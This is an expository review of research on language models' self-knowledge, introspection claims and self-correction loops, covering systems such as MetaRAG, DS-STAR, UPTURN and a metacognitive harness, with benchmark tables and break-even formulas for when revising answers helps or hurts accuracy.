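Moran and Whiting tested for a more specific ability, which they call individuated metacognition. A model with this ability can judge what it in particular can do, question by question and without attempting an answer. They asked 20 models yes-or-no questions about their abilities, using six benchmarks of 421 to 1,000 items each. For SQuAD, for example, they removed the background passage and asked whether the model could answer without it.

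Moran and Whiting's main test compares models in pairs. If models know their own abilities, one that says it can answer a question should do better on it than one that says it can't. They measured this with Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 0 when differences in confidence have no relation to differences in results and 1 when they match perfectly. The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on the olympiad problems of OmniMath and 0.072 on the mathematics benchmark MATH. When they compared only models of similar overall accuracy, the relation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

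The exception arose because models trained to reason, when asked whether they could solve a mathematics problem, often solved it first and then reported how it went. The relation was clearest between a reasoning model and a non-reasoning one, with a median τ of 0.129, and was not statistically significant between two models of the same type.

The models tended to be less confident on the same questions. On SQuAD, one common factor explained about 55% of the variation in their confidence. They differed mainly in the level of apparent difficulty at which they answered no. Moran and Whiting conclude that a model's estimate of difficulty predicts another model's results about as well as it predicts its own.

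They also asked selected models about their ability 20 times per question and compared the share of yes answers with the average judgement of all the models. The group's average predicted the model's results better in six of seven comparisons:

| Benchmark and model | AUROC, model's own judgement | AUROC, average of all models |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
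| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| OmniMath, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |

This comparison is weaker evidence than the pairwise test. Averaging over many models cancels out their individual errors, so the group could do better even if each model had some private information about its own abilities. Several of the models in the table are also old.

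Asking a model for a yes or no may be a poor way to find out what it has worked out. Moran and Whiting trained a basic classifier on the question and on surface features of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as its length and how often it contained words like "maybe", "wait" and "stuck". On three of the six benchmarks, the classifier predicted correctness better than the model's own judgement. On LegalBench, its AUROC was 0.788, compared with 0.474 for the model. Part of that advantage came from the questions, since a classifier given only the questions reached 0.662.

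Cacioli's battery appears to give stronger evidence of self-knowledge. Eight of the 20 models withdrew wrong answers at least 15 percentage points more often than right ones, averaged over five kinds of task. Accuracy didn't predict this ability. With DeepSeek R1 excluded, GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy but ninth for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked 13th for accuracy and second for telling them apart. R1 was unusual because it got nearly everything right on four of the tasks and still withdrew more than 90% of its answers.

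But the battery only compares a model's answers with each other, so a model that withdrew its answer whenever the question looked hard would also do well. Cacioli's results therefore fit Moran and Whiting's account, in which models share a sense of difficulty but apply very different thresholds. For example, Gemini 3 Flash's confidence ranked Cao and colleagues' problems well, yet the model kept at least 95% of its answers in Cacioli's battery, right or wrong. A model whose confidence is nearly always high would produce both results, although the two tests used different questions.

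Some researchers go further and claim that models can observe and report their own internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two kinds of experiment behind this claim. In one, researchers had sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in a model, and the model had learned to predict the groups from examples. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier predicted the groups as well as the model did, using only the input words before the model had processed them in context. When they used groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell to near what it would get by always guessing the larger group.

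In the other experiment, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic altered a model's activations to insert a concept and asked whether it noticed anything, which Claude models sometimes did. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could tell altered trials from normal ones, but they also frequently reported tampering in the prompt trials. When Llama was given a separate answer option for a manipulated prompt, it performed near chance. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient but leave open whether models can introspect.

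### A sense of difficulty as a trigger

A trigger only has to pick out answers that are more likely than average to be wrong, which doesn't require self-knowledge. Suppose 30 of 100 questions look hard, and an agent gets 18 of those wrong and 7 of the other 70. A trigger that sends back the 30 hard-looking questions catches 18 of the 25 errors, a detection rate of 72%. It also sends back 12 of the 75 right answers, a false alarm rate of 16%. Picking 30 questions at random would catch only seven or eight errors on average. The trigger's detection and false alarm rates don't depend on whether other models would have failed on the same questions.

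It also doesn't matter if the model forms its estimate by quietly solving the problem. Moran and Whiting set that behaviour aside because they were looking for self-knowledge without an attempt. An agent can legitimately make a quick attempt to find out whether a problem is hard, as long as the harness counts the compute used.

Self-knowledge would matter if the harness had to choose which of several models should get a question, because a sense of difficulty that the models share can't settle that choice. This shared sense is also least informative on questions of medium difficulty. Across all the SQuAD questions, the difficulty implied by the models' confidence had a correlation of 0.591 with the difficulty implied by their results. Excluding the questions on which nearly all the models agreed lowered the correlation to 0.230.

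In the example above, the gate also misses the seven errors on questions that look easy. The West answer is the same kind of error. Comparing a few return rates is not difficult, so a gate based on difficulty would probably let the answer through. The agent would find the missing June file only by checking the evidence for its answer.

### Doubt, effort and guessing

Cao and colleagues found that models did not consistently reason for longer when they were less confident. They divided each model's 100 problems into the 30% with the lowest confidence, the middle 40% and the top 30%, then compared the length of the model's reasoning in each group. Several open-weight models wrote more on the problems they were most confident about. Cao and colleagues' remedy is a controller outside the model that uses the confidence scores to decide whether to stop or retry.

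The finding fits some models better than others. Claude models often wrote less when they were confident, as expected if they were adjusting their effort sensibly. Length is also a crude measure of effort. A model's confidence after an attempt can't have guided the reasoning before it, so only the comparison with the earlier forecast directly tests control.

Tests of factual recall show more plainly what models do when they don't know, because they can decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model failed to answer correctly:

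$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 15 wrong and declines 15, its rate is 50%.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate at maximum effort was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort were both at 4%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier set of questions, a large improvement within one company's models. The newer set leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the 51% and 59% are not directly comparable.

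A model can have a low rate even if it answers few questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, scored 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. Conversely, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

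Moran and Whiting suggest that models guess because much recent training rewards answers that a program can check and gives a wrong answer the same zero as an admission of uncertainty. Guessing can therefore only raise the score. But some wrong answers in these tests come from high confidence in a false fact rather than from guessing under uncertainty, and the hallucination rate does not distinguish between the two.

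## What makes the agent go back, and to which step?

A warning sign affects what the agent does only if a rule links it to an action. The designer of a checking loop has to choose what triggers another pass, which step the agent returns to, what information the agent has on the new attempt, when the loop ends, and which part of the system does the checking.

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Every answer; a score below a threshold; a trained gate; a verdict that the evidence is insufficient; an outside failure, such as a crashed program |
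| Destination | The search, the plan, one faulty step, the calculation, the user, or a decision not to answer |
| What the next attempt sees | Nothing from before; short notes; the old answer; the full old reasoning |
| Stopping rule | The check passes; the answer stops changing; the agent reaches a limit on rounds or money |
| Checker | The same model in the same context; the same model in a fresh context; another model; ordinary code |

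The step the agent goes back to should depend on what went wrong. In the return-rate example, the agent answered "West" without reading the June file, so it has to go back to its search. If it had read the file but left June out of the average, it would only need to redo the calculation. If "return rate" could mean a share of items or a share of revenue, only the user can settle which was meant. If no June file exists, further work won't help, so the agent should narrow its answer or decline to give one.

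### From rewriting to searching again

The two best-known early methods, both from 2023, each go back to one fixed step. Self-Refine goes back to the text of the answer, which the model criticises and rewrites. Reflexion goes back to the beginning of the task, with a written lesson from the failed attempt. It needs some signal that the attempt failed, and in one later test on a small model it never received one.

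Neither method has a specific remedy for a missing document, but two methods for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) do. Self-RAG (2023) trained a model to write special markers as it worked, indicating whether to search, whether a passage was relevant and whether the passage supported what the model had written. Corrective RAG (2024) used a small separate model to score the retrieved passages before the answer was written. If the scores are too low, the system discards the passages and searches the web.

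Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, went further with MetaRAG, which tries to diagnose the fault before choosing where to go. A small question-answering model reads the same passages as the main model and gives its own answer. If the two answers are too dissimilar, the system runs two tests. It asks the main model whether it could answer reliably from memory, and it uses an entailment model to judge whether the passages contain enough information. The results determine the next step:

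| Which source is sufficient? | Next step |
|---|---|
| Neither memory nor passages | Write a query for the missing fact and search again |
| Memory only | Answer again without the passages |
| Passages only | Answer again from the passages alone |
| Both | Recheck statements that the passages don't support, with advice on common reasoning errors |

The second row sacrifices support for a better chance of being correct, since the new answer rests on nothing that the user can inspect.

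Zhou and colleagues tested MetaRAG on 500 questions from the 2WikiMultiHopQA benchmark, which require facts from several Wikipedia pages. It matched the reference answer exactly on 42.8% of them, compared with 31.8% for Reflexion. Its score fell to 30.6% without the two sufficiency tests, but only to 40.6% without the list of common reasoning errors. On these questions, checking for missing knowledge helped much more than checking for common reasoning errors.

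### Choosing a trigger

MetaRAG's trigger is a threshold on the similarity of the two answers, and Zhou and colleagues got their best results at 0.4. Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, rebuilt the system and got different results. With a later version of GPT-3.5 and a new sample of 500 questions, MetaRAG scored 33.4% at that threshold. It still had the best exact-match score among the methods they compared it with, but two of the others did better on a measure that gives partial credit. Lowering the threshold, so that fewer answers went back, improved the results up to a point:

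| Threshold | Exact match | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33.4% | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 37.8% | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 38.1% | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 35.4% | 1.1 |

A threshold that suits one version of a model may be too strict or too lenient for the next, and someone has to set it again.

A trained gate can be more accurate and use fewer model calls, as long as conditions stay the same. Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková also tested SIM-RAG, which uses a small trained critic to judge when the system has retrieved enough. With GPT-3.5 on another set of questions, HotpotQA, SIM-RAG scored 42.2% with 6.5 model calls per question, while MetaRAG scored 34.2% with 14.9. But when they used Llama 3.3 as the main model and added a component that reorders search results, SIM-RAG's score fell from 43.1% to 21.4%, while MetaRAG's rose slightly. They suspect the critic had learned to judge one particular style of search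 result.

A verdict on the evidence depends on which model gives it and what that model tests. For 2WikiMultiHopQA questions that needed a search, the main model judged the retrieved passages sufficient only 33.6% of the time, while the entailment model found that they supported the system's answer 72.9% of the time. A loop that used the first verdict would search again for about two thirds of these questions, and one that used the second would do so for about a quarter. Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková conclude that the necessary facts were often already in the passages and that the model had trouble connecting them. In those cases, search would be the wrong step to return to, and could bury the useful passages under irrelevant ones.

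When an outside failure, such as a crashed program, makes the agent go back, the harness can send the model the error message and prompt it to fix the problem.

### DS-STAR: extend the plan or cut it back

*DS-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a data-analysis agent built for questions like the one about return rates. Its main parts are separate prompts to one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent first writes a short script for each data file that prints details such as its column names. A planner then proposes one step at a time, a coder turns the plan into a program, and a verifier judges whether the plan and its results are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, a router decides whether to add a step or go back.

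```
describe every data file
plan = [first step]
write and run the code for the plan
repeat at most 20 times:
    verdict = verifier(question, plan, code, result)
    if verdict is "sufficient": leave the loop
    choice = router(question, plan, result, file descriptions)
    if choice is "step n is wrong":
        delete step n and every step after it
    add the planner's next step
    write and run the code for the new plan
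put the answer in the required format and deliver it
```

The router deletes a faulty step rather than having it edited because Nam and colleagues found that the model often replaced a wrong step with an overcomplicated one, which the router then flagged again. After the deletion, the planner writes a new step using the latest result.

They tested DS-STAR on DABStep, a set of 450 questions about seven shared data files. On the 378 hard questions it scored 45.24%, compared with 12.70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro without an agent and 41.01% for the best competing agent. It also beat the best alternative on two other benchmarks, by 4.9 and 1.5 points. They then removed or changed one part at a time:

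| Version | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87.50% | 45.24% |
| No file descriptions | 75.00% | 26.98% |
| No verifier: the whole plan at once, accepted if the code runs | 83.33% | 34.66% |
| No router: the agent can only add steps | 79.17% | 39.95% |
| Verifier sees only the question and the plan | 83.33% | 43.92% |
| Verifier uses Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model | 83.33% | 42.59% |

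The ability to go back added about 5 points on hard questions. The verifier's effect is harder to isolate because the version without it also lacked step-by-step planning. The largest loss came from removing the file descriptions, which help the agent before it has anything to check.

Hiding the code and its output from the verifier led to only 5 fewer correct answers on the 378 hard questions. This suggests that the verifier mostly judges whether the plan looks like a complete way to answer the question, and makes less use of what the program found. It also seems to accept many wrong answers. Hard questions took an average of 5.6 rounds. If that average includes the questions that reached the limit of 20, at most 28% can have reached it, so the verifier must have passed answers to at least 72% of the hard questions, although only 45% were answered correctly.

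The extra work is fairly cheap. On ten development questions, DS-STAR cost an average of $0.23 and took 176 seconds, while ReAct, a simpler agent that alternates reasoning with tool calls, cost $0.09 and took 73 seconds. Nam and colleagues did not test how well ReAct would do with several attempts for the same money.

### The return-rate question in a DS-STAR-style loop

Suppose the agent starts with this plan:

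1. Load the January to March files for every region.
2. Load the second-quarter files, from a list that leaves out West's June file.
3. Average the monthly rates for each region and quarter.
4. Find the region with the largest fall.

The program runs and prints "West, from 8.0% to 5.1%", along with the number of months behind each rate. The verifier's prompt includes a completeness test, which calls for six monthly rates per region. West has five, so the verifier returns "insufficient", and the loop continues:

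| Round | Verifier's finding | Router's choice | New step and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West has two months in the second quarter | Step 2 is wrong | Delete steps 2 to 4; load every second-quarter file, including West's June |
| 2 | The data are complete, but there are no quarterly rates | Add a step | Weight each monthly rate by sales; West's second-quarter rate is 7.1% |
| 3 | There is no comparison between regions | Add a step | West fell by 0.9 points and North by 1.5 |
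| 4 | Sufficient | None | Deliver "North, by 1.5 points" |

The files in this example also include monthly sales. Sales were level throughout the period, so West's weighted rate is 7.1%, the same as the plain average of its three months.

The agent kept its first step, so the planner did not have to work out that step again, although each new program still runs the whole plan from the start. If the router had identified step 3 as the error instead, the agent would have recalculated the average from the same two months and got 5.1% again.

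The loop also depends on what the program prints. If it had printed only "West, 2.9 points", the verifier would have had to spot the gap in the list of file names in the code. A designer can make such gaps much easier to spot by requiring every total or average to include the number of items used to compute it.

### The metacognitive harness: short notes and a separate selector

When the harness that Cao and colleagues built goes back, it always makes a new attempt at the whole problem. They focused their design on what triggers a retry and what information each part of the system receives. A small classifier decides whether to stop or try again, using the two confidence scores described earlier, one from before the first attempt and one from after each attempt. They trained the classifier on 100 problems with known answers.

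```
forecast = confidence before any attempt
notes = []
repeat at most 4 times:
    attempt = solve(problem, forecast, notes)
    if classifier(forecast, attempt.confidence) trusts it: leave the loop
    add the answer, its confidence and the reason for that confidence to notes
if there was one attempt: deliver its answer
otherwise: a fresh call reads all the attempts in random order and picks one
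```

The notes record what the model had been unsure about but leave out its old reasoning, because Cao and colleagues wanted to avoid anchoring, the tendency to reproduce an earlier attempt that is in view. The prompt also asks for a different method. The final selector gets the reasoning and answers but no confidence scores, because those scores barely differ between attempts at the same problem. It has to choose an existing answer, since a model free to write its own often produced a new wrong one.

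In one question, the model had to name the present-day Vietnamese province where the Ming general Mu Sheng suffered his first major defeat. Its forecast was 0.30, and its confidence after the first attempt was 0.18. It used all four attempts and named four different provinces, and the selector picked the right one, Nam Dinh. On an easy programming problem, the forecast was also 0.30, but the confidence after the attempt was 0.99, so the harness stopped there.

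With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, Cao and colleagues compared the harness with other ways of spending more computation on 1,859 science, programming and image questions:

| Method | Accuracy | Attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Self-Refine | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Prompting the model to keep reasoning | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Four attempts, best one chosen by a reward model | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
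| Four attempts, final answer from a language model that reads them all | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Metacognitive harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The gain came from questions the model was unsure about. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% in the group with the lowest confidence after the first attempt, but fell from 67% to 64% in the group with the highest.

Cao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the use of confidence to direct the retries. Their own ablation, on 100 questions, gives that explanation little support:

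| Version | Accuracy (95% interval) | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 47.0% (37–57) | 2.58 |
| Retries at random, same number of attempts | 45.7% (43–48) | 2.58 |
| No notes from earlier attempts | 45.0% (35–55) | 4.00 |
| No forecast | 45.0% (35–55) | 2.83 |
| No confidence after the attempt | 42.0% (33–52) | 3.06 |
| Full old reasoning in view | 40.0% (31–50) | 3.09 |

A single attempt scored 44.0% on the same questions. The full harness beat random retries by 1.3 points, or about one question, and the intervals overlap heavily. The classifier did recognise good answers. When the harness stopped after one attempt, the answer was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when it stopped at random. But this hardly changed the final score. Showing the full old reasoning lowered the score by seven questions, which fits the worry about anchoring, though again the sample is too small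 to be sure.

The main comparison is large enough to show a real gain over a single attempt, but not to show what caused it. The harness differs from the four-attempt methods in its gate, its notes and its selector, and any of these could explain the difference. At least one of the harness's attempts was right on 64.0% of the science questions, with an average of 1.4 attempts per question, compared with 63.0% for four independent attempts. Well-chosen retries alone seem unlikely to explain this result, and the harness's prompts may also have improved the first attempt.

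The table also leaves out majority voting, the obvious low-compute alternative. In one of the worked examples, a "string-consensus" step comes before the selector and apparently accepts an answer when enough attempts agree, so some of the harness's gain may come from voting.

Like Oh's arithmetic problems, these questions include all the information needed to answer them. The harness can't send an agent to look for a missing file, and Cao and colleagues have not yet tested it on long agent tasks.

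### UPTURN: going back to a point inside the reasoning

A model that reasons in one long text has no numbered steps for a router to choose from. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) present UPTURN, which learns where to cut the text. They first took failed solutions to competition mathematics problems, cut each at ten evenly spaced points and had the model continue 16 times from every cut. In the examples they show, continuations from early cuts often succeeded, but beyond a certain point the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. An agent should therefore go back to a point before that drop, while keeping the useful work that precedes it.

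UPTURN uses a small gate to flag answers that are probably wrong. A second small network then scores every paragraph break in the flagged solution, and the harness deletes everything after the highest-scoring one. Jeon and colleagues trained this second network by trying different cuts and rewarding those that led to correct final answers, so nobody had to label the faulty steps.

The harness then adds the instruction "Resolve this concisely." Jeon and colleagues found that the model changed course far more often when an instruction came as a new user message than when the same words were put inside its own reasoning, where it tended to carry on as before. Even an empty user message helped.

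One test compared 32 fresh attempts per problem with 16 attempts that UPTURN could each correct once. Averaged over four models and six sets of mathematics problems, 37.1% of the fresh attempts and 55.3% of the UPTURN attempts gave the right answer. When the gate picked a single answer to each problem, the scores were 52.0% for fresh attempts and 63.0% for UPTURN.

Much of that advantage comes from a tight limit of 8,192 tokens per solution. One of the models often ran out of tokens before it finished, and telling it to be concise is an obvious remedy. With three times the limit, UPTURN's lead disappeared on both Qwen3 models, though it kept a 7-point lead on the DeepSeek model. Correcting every solution gave almost the same result, 55.2%, so the gate mainly saved computation.

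### Who does the checking?

The simplest checker is the model that wrote the answer, working in the same context with its reasoning still in view. In a fresh context without that reasoning, the model reads the answer as it would read one from another source, but it still has the same knowledge and blind spots.

Hou, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Critique*, divide the work further with MetaCrit, a system that calls the same model four times. The first call answers the question. The second, the monitor, assesses the answer but may not rewrite it. The third uses that assessment to criticise the reasoning, and the fourth combines everything into a final response. All four calls run on every question, so MetaCrit has no trigger, and only the size of the correction varies.

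With GPT-3.5 Turbo, MetaCrit scored 94.12% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It scored 75.28% without the monitor and 76.62% without the critic. On four further tests of knowledge and social bias, removing either part usually lowered the score much less, for example by under 2 points on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. MetaCrit's four calls cost about five times as much as one ordinary step-by-step answer.

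Hou and colleagues argue that criticism has to be selective. Their evidence is that Self-Refine's score on TruthfulQA fell from 75.89% to 18.23% when they added the line "Distinguish trick questions if needed" to the prompts of eight other methods, including Self-Refine. But MetaCrit also criticises every answer, so the experiment doesn't compare selective with constant criticism. It suggests that a warning about trick questions can greatly lower scores when it is in the prompt that produces the answer. A separate check doesn't guarantee good results either. In the same tests, Oh's monitor-generate-verify procedure, which did well on arithmetic, scored 51.83% on TruthfulQA, compared with a published 70.38% for ordinary step-by-step prompting.

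The model that checks an answer can be much smaller than the one that wrote it. Zhou and colleagues found that a question-answering model with 0.77 billion parameters was a better trigger for MetaRAG than a general chat model with 13 billion. UPTURN's gate, which uses a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read solutions, ranked right answers above wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.962. Both were trained for their particular kind of question and could do much worse in a new setting, as SIM-RAG did.

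### When to stop

A loop that ends only when the check passes may never end, so every system here has a limit. UPTURN allows one correction, the metacognitive harness four attempts, MetaRAG five rounds and DS-STAR twenty. The right limit depends on whether another round brings in anything new. DS-STAR's accuracy on hard questions kept rising as Nam and colleagues raised the limit from 5 to 20, because each round could add a step and produce a new result. MetaRAG's accuracy peaked at five rounds and then fell slightly. Most of UPTURN's gain came from the first correction. When Jeon and colleagues allowed up to three corrections and replaced the solution every time, one model kept improving and another got slightly worse after the second.

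These systems have less developed methods for handling a check that still fails when the limit is reached. DS-STAR writes an answer from whatever plan it has at that point. In the metacognitive harness, a selector picks one of the attempts, even if the classifier rated none of them as trustworthy. Cao and colleagues modelled this harness on Nelson and Narens' account of memory search, in which a person can also stop searching and give no answer, but the harness does not include that option.

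The omission would matter for the return-rate question if West's June file did not exist. DS-STAR would use all twenty rounds and then name a region anyway. The agent should instead report that West averaged 5.1% over April and May, that June is missing, and that the June figure could decide whether West or North had the larger fall.

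## When does a second look improve the answer, and when does it spoil it?

A second pass can correct some wrong answers and spoil some right ones. Comparing accuracy before and after shows only the net effect. To predict how another pass will change accuracy, a designer needs three numbers: the initial accuracy $p$, the correction rate $c$ (the share of initially wrong answers that are right after the second pass) and the corruption rate $g$ (the share of initially right answers that are wrong after it).

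### The break-even point

The right answers after the second pass are the ones that survived, $p(1-g)$, plus the ones that the pass repaired, $(1-p)c$. Subtracting the initial accuracy gives the change:

$$\Delta = p(1-g) + (1-p)c - p = (1-p)c - pg$$

This is bookkeeping, so it holds for any set of answers scored by the same rule both times. The second pass therefore raises accuracy only if

$$c > \frac{p}{1-p}\,g$$

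Suppose an agent reviews its answers and corrects 35% of the wrong ones but spoils 5% of the right ones. If 80 of 100 answers are right at first, it corrects 7 of the other 20 and spoils 4 of the 80, for a gain of 3 points. If 95 are right at first, it corrects 1.75 and spoils 4.75 on average, for a loss of 3 points, because it has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil.

With a corruption rate of 5%, the correction rate needed to break even rises steeply:

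| Initial accuracy | Correction rate needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 97% | impossible |

Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that if an agent starts at 95% accuracy, a second look will lower that accuracy if it makes more than 1 in 19 correct answers wrong, even if it repairs every error.

The formula also gives repairs and spoiled answers equal weight. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gives a version with a separate weight for harm. If a spoiled answer counts double, the agent that starts at 80% loses 1 point instead of gaining 3.

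### Repeated rounds

If the harness repeats the revision and both rates stay constant, the accuracy after each round depends only on the accuracy before it:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t(1-g) + (1-p_t)c$$

Accuracy stops changing when repairs and losses balance, so that $(1-p)c = pg$. Solving for $p$ gives the limit:

$$p^* = \frac{c}{c+g} = \frac{0.35}{0.35+0.05} = 87.5\%$$

Each round of revision multiplies the distance from the limit by $1-c-g$, here 0.6. An agent that starts at 80% accuracy reaches 83.0%, 84.8% and 85.9% in three rounds, while one that starts at 95% falls to 92.0%, 90.2% and 89.1%. Even a single round raises accuracy if it starts below the limit and lowers it if it starts above.

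Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this limit and tested it on eight models and eight benchmarks. They measured the rates in one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predicted and actual curves matched closely when plotted together. A perfect checker never lets a right answer change, so $g$ is 0 and accuracy climbs towards 100%.

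Constant rates are a strong assumption, however, because an agent tends to repair its easiest errors first. Suppose it has 20 wrong answers. Ten are slips, which it repairs 70% of the time, and ten come from false beliefs, which it never repairs. It corrects 7 of the 20 in the first round, or 35%. Only 3 of the remaining 13 are slips, so its correction rate falls to about 16% in the second round.

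The rates can also depend on what the model sees. Yang and colleagues showed the model only its latest answer in each round. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, kept all earlier answers in view. When models wrote free text, they made many useful changes in the early rounds but increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones in later rounds. They rarely changed their answers when choosing from a list of options.

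Predictions of accuracy can also get worse when the mix of questions changes. Reitich gave one model another model's worked solutions to arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity. A single pair of rates predicted accuracy to within 0.8 points on average when the mix of levels stayed the same, but missed by 7.1 points when the test used only one level. Using separate rates for each level cut that error to 3.8 points.

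### From GPT-4 to 29 open models

The best-known negative result comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 reviewed its answers to 200 GSM8K problems without outside feedback. Correct answers fell from 191 to 183.

Reitich later worked out how many corrections and corruptions could produce those totals. GPT-4 started with only nine wrong answers, so it repaired between 0 and 9 of them and spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones. Its corruption rate was therefore between 4% and 9%, but its correction rate could have been anything from 0 to 100%. In another version of the experiment, Huang and colleagues used the answer key to prevent GPT-4 from revising answers that were already right. The score then rose to 195, which means GPT-4 repaired exactly four of the nine.

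Zhang's study covers far more models, but none of the leading commercial ones. It tests 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K, and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, 10 of the 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of the 26 on Corr2Cause.

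For some settings, Zhang also reports how many answers changed in each direction:

| Model and benchmark | Initial accuracy | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
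| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | +11.2 |

The two Llama models repaired the same share of their errors. The 8B model spoiled right answers more than three times as often as the 70B model, but its accuracy still rose 25.5 points because it started with 1,089 wrong answers and only 230 right ones. The 70B model's initial accuracy was just above its break-even point of about 86.5%.

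### Better reasoning or better formatting?

A program that scores answers must first find each answer in the model's text. If the text breaks off early or uses the wrong format, the program marks the answer wrong. A second pass that only restates the same answer in a form the program can read then counts as a correction.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured this effect by separating out the questions on which the program could read both answers. Revision appeared to raise the MMLU score of Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, by 8.0 points. But changes between two readable answers lowered the score by 2.3 points, and the rest of the difference came from answers that had become readable or unreadable. For the 9B version, revision appeared to add 14.5 points, but changes between readable answers accounted for only 0.8 of them. When they forced both of the 9B model's answers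 into a readable form, the gain was 5.3 points, so formatting probably explains most of the apparent 14.5-point gain, but perhaps not all of it.

The same problem may affect Zhang's largest gain on GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B solved only 17.4% of the problems at first, whereas it scored 67–75% in Oh's tests. Many of its first answers may have been cut off or unreadable, and the second pass may just have finished them. Zhang warns that output limits and answer extraction can change the measured rates.

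Formatting may also exaggerate the losses from revision. Devstral 2, a coding model, fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ after revision. Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so many of the revised answers were probably either unreadable or systematically reversed.

### Sending back only some answers

A gate can avoid some of the losses by leaving most right answers alone. If answers that it doesn't send back stay unchanged, both rates split into two factors:

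$$c = D \times R \qquad\qquad g = F \times L$$

$D$ is the detection rate, and $R$ is the repair rate, the share of detected errors that the second pass fixes. $F$ is the false alarm rate, the share of right answers sent back, and $L$ is the chance that a right answer comes out wrong after being sent back. For example, a correction rate of 35% could come from detecting 70% of errors and repairing half of them, and a corruption rate of 5% could come from sending back 10% of right answers and making half of them wrong.

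The break-even condition then becomes

$$\frac{D}{F} > \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{L}{R}$$

If $L$ and $R$ are equal, the detection rate must be more than 4 times the false alarm rate at an initial accuracy of 80%, and more than 19 times at 95%. In this example it is 7 times as high. An agent that is usually right therefore needs a very selective gate, or a second pass that rarely changes a right answer.

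Zhang trained gates to decide whether to revise, using features of the first answer such as its length, its token probabilities and whether it was readable. A gate has to beat the two simple policies of keeping every first answer and accepting every revision.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
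| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 21.7% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

On BoolQ, revision without the gate lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 8.5 points, while revision with the gate raised it by 5.2. For Llama 3.1 8B, revision alone produced nearly all of the gain, and the gate added only 0.6 points. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the gate eliminated the entire 27.6-point gain from revision.

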